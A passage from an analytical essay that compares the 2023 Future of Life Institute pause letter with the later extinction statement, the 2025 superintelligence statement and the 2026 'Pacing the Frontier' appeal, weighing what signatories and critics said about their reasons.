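Yudkowsky and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors both objected to the phrase "human-competitive". He thought it directed attention to AI that was not yet dangerous enough, while they thought it exaggerated what AI could do. The drafters chose wording broad enough for many people to sign, but it gave people with firm views on either side a reason to refuse.

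Yudkowsky compared the letter with what he thought was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, while the other critics compared it with harms they could already document. It could easily fail both tests, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that it struck a sensible balance. It could also contain too little about alignment to justify an indefinite shutdown and still too much for people who thought the subject was taking attention from workers and artists.

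The critics' reading is some evidence that worry about advanced AI was prominent in the letter, even though the drafters hardly used the word "alignment". The critics were responding to its phrases about nonhuman minds and loss of control, but also to its publisher. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization", so they may have found more concern about alignment in it than if a consumer group had published the same text.

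Critics who complained of hype disagreed about which of the letter's questions were reasonable. Tech Policy Press quoted Bender as saying she was glad the drafters had asked about propaganda and untruth, but that the questions that followed were "unhinged AI hype". Kapoor and Narayanan thought the fear of propaganda was speculative too. Bender later restated the broader objection with Alex Hanna in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which lists wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography among the real harms.

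Yudkowsky and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors did agree that AI companies should not be free to carry on just because nobody has proved them dangerous. In their DAIR Institute statement, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors said the firms that make and release generative AI should be responsible for its safety. Yudkowsky wanted no further scaling until somebody had solved alignment. Both positions put the burden of proof on companies, but they would require a company to show very different things. A firm that documented its data, paid its moderators properly and took responsibility for its chatbot's errors would satisfy much of what the *Stochastic Parrots* authors asked for, but Yudkowsky would still want it to stop training larger models.

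## How later appeals by the same people stated their reasons

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter in March, but he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention jobs or propaganda, or ask anyone to stop anything.

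The company heads could therefore agree with the sentence and carry on training. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023), whose reporter remarked that the 22-word sentence hardly had more. Aaronson signed too, although he had not joined the calls for a pause. Evidently a person can think extinction deserves the world's attention without supporting a halt to training. Supporting the letter's demand takes a further belief, for instance that companies in a race won't be careful enough, or that developers should have to show a system is safe before they build it.

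The organisers wrote in an introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and hoped a short statement would make this easier. David Krueger, the AI researcher who suggested the format, wanted one sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree on it. If experts found it hard to talk about extinction in public that spring, the absence of the word "extinction" from the March letter is weaker evidence that the drafters weren't thinking about it. Tegmark's later remark about pent-up anxiety is also consistent with experts finding it hard to speak publicly.

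The same caution applies to what the May statement leaves out. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks society was already grappling with. He evidently still thought these risks mattered, though he left them out of the statement.

### How many of the letter's first twenty signatories signed

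The Future of Life Institute put its most prominent signatories at the top of the letter's list. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of 5 May 2023, at least eleven of the first twenty also signed the extinction statement:

- **Signed both:** Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Valerie Pisano of Mila, Connor Leahy, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.
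- **No confirmed signature on the May statement:** Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, the physicist John Hopfield, Evan Sharp of Pinterest, Chris Larsen of the payments company Ripple, Craig Peters of Getty Images, and Tom Gruber, who led the team that designed Siri.

Three of the eleven (Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre) helped to found the institute, so their signatures are evidence more about the organisers than about the people they recruited. Without them, the count is eight out of seventeen. The institute also chose which names to list first, so these twenty are a poor guide to the other 30,000 or so signatories. Still, the overlap shows that more than a few of the letter's leading supporters took extinction seriously.

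A missing name does not prove disagreement. Some people may not have been invited or may not have replied. Others may have agreed about the risk but disliked a statement that included no request, or one that company heads could sign without changing their plans. Wozniak and Harari, for example, are missing, but both signed a 2025 appeal whose introduction mentions human extinction. They could have changed their minds in the meantime.

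The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted at the launch that Gary Marcus was missing, which one would expect given his doubts about how close artificial general intelligence was. His absence would still be as ambiguous as Gruber's if his own posts didn't make his motives clear.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer considered every word. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the May statement, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". If a careful reader could sign a 22-word statement without focusing on its most important word, people who signed the 600-word March letter may well have skimmed parts of it.

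At least five of the March signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study also signed the May statement: Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti. The researchers had done most of their interviews about a month earlier and had found only a few people who shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Signing the May statement was still consistent with having other main concerns. Rosman, for example, talked mainly about fraud and unemployment, but he could also have thought that extinction deserved priority. The study is therefore better evidence of people's main worries than of the full range of risks they took seriously.

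The statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Isola had told the MIT researchers that he was most worried about people using AI as they intended, including in war. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the March letter, also signed, and the risks in her paper with Bucknall don't require misalignment. Signing the May statement therefore doesn't show that someone was worried about alignment difficulty.

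### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its own short appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the plan to build it has "strong public buy-in". The count on its website has since reached 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō.

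The harms appear in an introductory paragraph, and the list is still mixed. It corresponds to the letter's four questions roughly as follows.

| March 2023 letter | October 2025 introduction |
|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | Not mentioned |
| Automating away all the jobs | "Human economic obsolescence" |
| Nonhuman minds that replace us | Obsolescence and "disempowerment" |
| Loss of control of our civilization | Loss of "control" |
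| Not among the questions | Loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity |
| Not among the questions | National security risks |
| Not among the questions | "Potential human extinction" |

Propaganda is the only one of the letter's worries missing from the 2025 appeal. The simpler explanation is that the appeal concerns superintelligence, which isn't needed to flood the internet with lies, though the institute may have lost interest in the issue. The addition of extinction matters more. The institute was now willing to use the word in an appeal to the general public, and it still listed economic and political harms beside it. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that the broader harms in 2023 were only a polite substitute for a fear the drafters did not want to name. Those harms may still have been included to attract signatures, because a long list helps with that even when extinction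 is on it.

The demand is much easier to connect to loss of control than the one in 2023. In the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote that leading experts warn that "we do not know how to control superintelligence". (The web copy is dated March 2026, five months after the launch.) The warning comes close to saying outright that alignment is difficult, which the 2023 letter never does. Hardin added that the signatories were not calling for slower AI development and wanted controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. The prohibition would let a company keep improving such tools and replacing workers with them.

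The new target, superintelligence, is harder to measure than the old one, GPT-4. Regulators could at least have limited computation to hold systems to GPT-4's level, but nobody has a similar measure for superintelligence, and a laboratory might not know beforehand which training run would produce it. The definition also varies. In the statement's introduction, superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in Hardin's release it outperforms them on "most". A system that beat everyone at three quarters of such tasks would be prohibited under Hardin's definition but not under the introduction's.

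### A condition compared with a number of months

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no conditions for resuming training. A prohibition with conditions would stay in force until someone met them, even if six months passed and nothing had been learned. If the institute had asked for this in 2023, the letter would be much stronger evidence for the alignment difficulty explanation.

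But the condition about scientific consensus covers more than alignment. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will be* developed safely, which takes more than somebody knowing a safe way to do it. Even if every laboratory had a reliable alignment method, a scientist might still refuse to join the consensus because they expected one careless company to skip it, or Russell's "Dr. Evil" to use it for his own purposes. The condition depends on whether outsiders can trust the whole effort to build superintelligence, which makes it a demanding version of the burden of proof.

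The 2025 statement's requirement of public buy-in has even less to do with alignment. Voters could accept that a system was safe and still reject it because it would leave them without work or influence. The 2023 letter gave the broader harms as reasons for a pause but didn't clearly make ending the pause depend on them. Under the 2025 statement, a public that cared about those harms could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. The requirement also addresses the letter's complaint about "unelected tech leaders" by giving the public something like a veto, although the statement doesn't specify whether a vote, a law or an opinion poll would count as buy-in.

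The institute published a poll with the statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the 5% option, which would include anyone who was unsure. The 64% figure supports his case better because it comes from a question about something like the institute's proposal.

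Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. A scientist writing in Asia Times called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause sought in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing extinction. These descriptions are closer than they sound, because a safety requirement that developers can't meet for decades would work as a ban for that long, though Russell thought there was a feasible path to meeting it.

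His argument is almost the same as the one he gave on the radio in April 2023. He now mentioned a much larger harm and placed the safeguard before development instead of before release, but both times he wanted the developer to show that the system was safe.

Bengio's emphasis had changed more. In 2023 he gave misuse and concentrated power as his reasons for signing. In 2025 he still cited misuse but added misalignment, saying that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

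The other quotations in Hardin's release are nearly as varied as the reasons people gave for signing in 2023. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, objected to smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control". Harari thought superintelligence was unnecessary and would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization". Aguirre complained that companies were racing to build AI designed to replace people, and that nobody had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make huge sums from advertisements.

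Gordon-Levitt's worry fits the demand about as badly as the worry about propaganda fitted a halt to training. Chatbots that fall far short of superintelligence can harm children and show them advertisements, and the prohibition would not affect those chatbots. He said big technology companies really mean this sort of product when they say "superintelligence", so he may have been signing against the companies more than against the technology the institute had defined. The signatories did not all share one motive, even though the demand was only two lines long and had explicit conditions.

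### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Willison's list of notable signatories includes Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and Sutskever had also signed the 2023 extinction statement.

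According to Notebookcheck's summary, the employees started from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to building AI that can itself build AI. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast people can work. The signatories thought society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first, and nobody has the tools to slow all the leading developers at once.

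The frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace of development now. The tools would have to include a way to verify that everyone had slowed down. The 2023 letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause to begin immediately, while the employees were in effect asking the government to help make such a pause possible.

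Tegmark's argument in Time about unaligned superintelligence had already started from the fear of automated research. The employees' request is compatible with his worry but doesn't depend on it. Faster research would leave less time for alignment, but also less time to retrain workers, write laws or defend hospitals against hackers, and the phrase "emerging risks" covers all of these.

The employees were vaguer about harms than the institute had been in 2023. Fortune (2026) called their letter "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that they may have been responding to the regulatory environment. The US government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so employees of those companies had reasons for careful wording that were largely unrelated to the harms they feared.

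They were much clearer about the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed that progress might soon require a slowdown, but believed that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. The institute had made the same argument in its 2023 FAQ. Three years later, over a thousand people inside the companies were publicly describing that pressure, which makes the institute's account more credible.

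The employees' letter is weak evidence about why people signed the March letter, because the employees were mostly a different group and were reacting to systems that did not exist in 2023. It does show that people who fear a race can ask for coordination with almost no agreement about which harm is worst. The 2023 signatories could have done the same, but only their own statements can establish whether they did.

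### How far later evidence reaches back

The extinction statement is the most useful of these comparisons because it came only two months after the letter. Even in that time, the letter had made the subject easier to discuss, and critics, journalists and colleagues had been asking signatories what they really feared. Bengio signed both documents, and if he hadn't explained that his view changed around that time, his signatures would suggest that it had stayed the same.

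The 2025 statement comes from the same institute, with the same president and executive director, so it is better evidence of the organisers' views than of the other signatories' views. It is consistent with three explanations. The organisers may have cared about control in 2023 and asked for six months because that seemed achievable, they may have become more worried as models improved, or they may have asked for more because the modest request had failed. Tegmark's April 2023 essay is stronger evidence for the first explanation than the statement is, since he was already writing about unaligned superintelligence before either of the other two could have applied.

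The institute's later appeals still raised economic and political harms as well as loss of control. This modestly supports the view that both kinds of worry in the letter were the organisers' own. If the institute had dropped every economic and political harm once it could speak openly about extinction, the letter's questions about jobs and propaganda would seem to have been added for show. Its early warnings about loss of control would seem like a passing reaction to GPT-4 if it had stopped repeating them. The later texts don't show why other people signed in March 2023 if they never gave their reasons.
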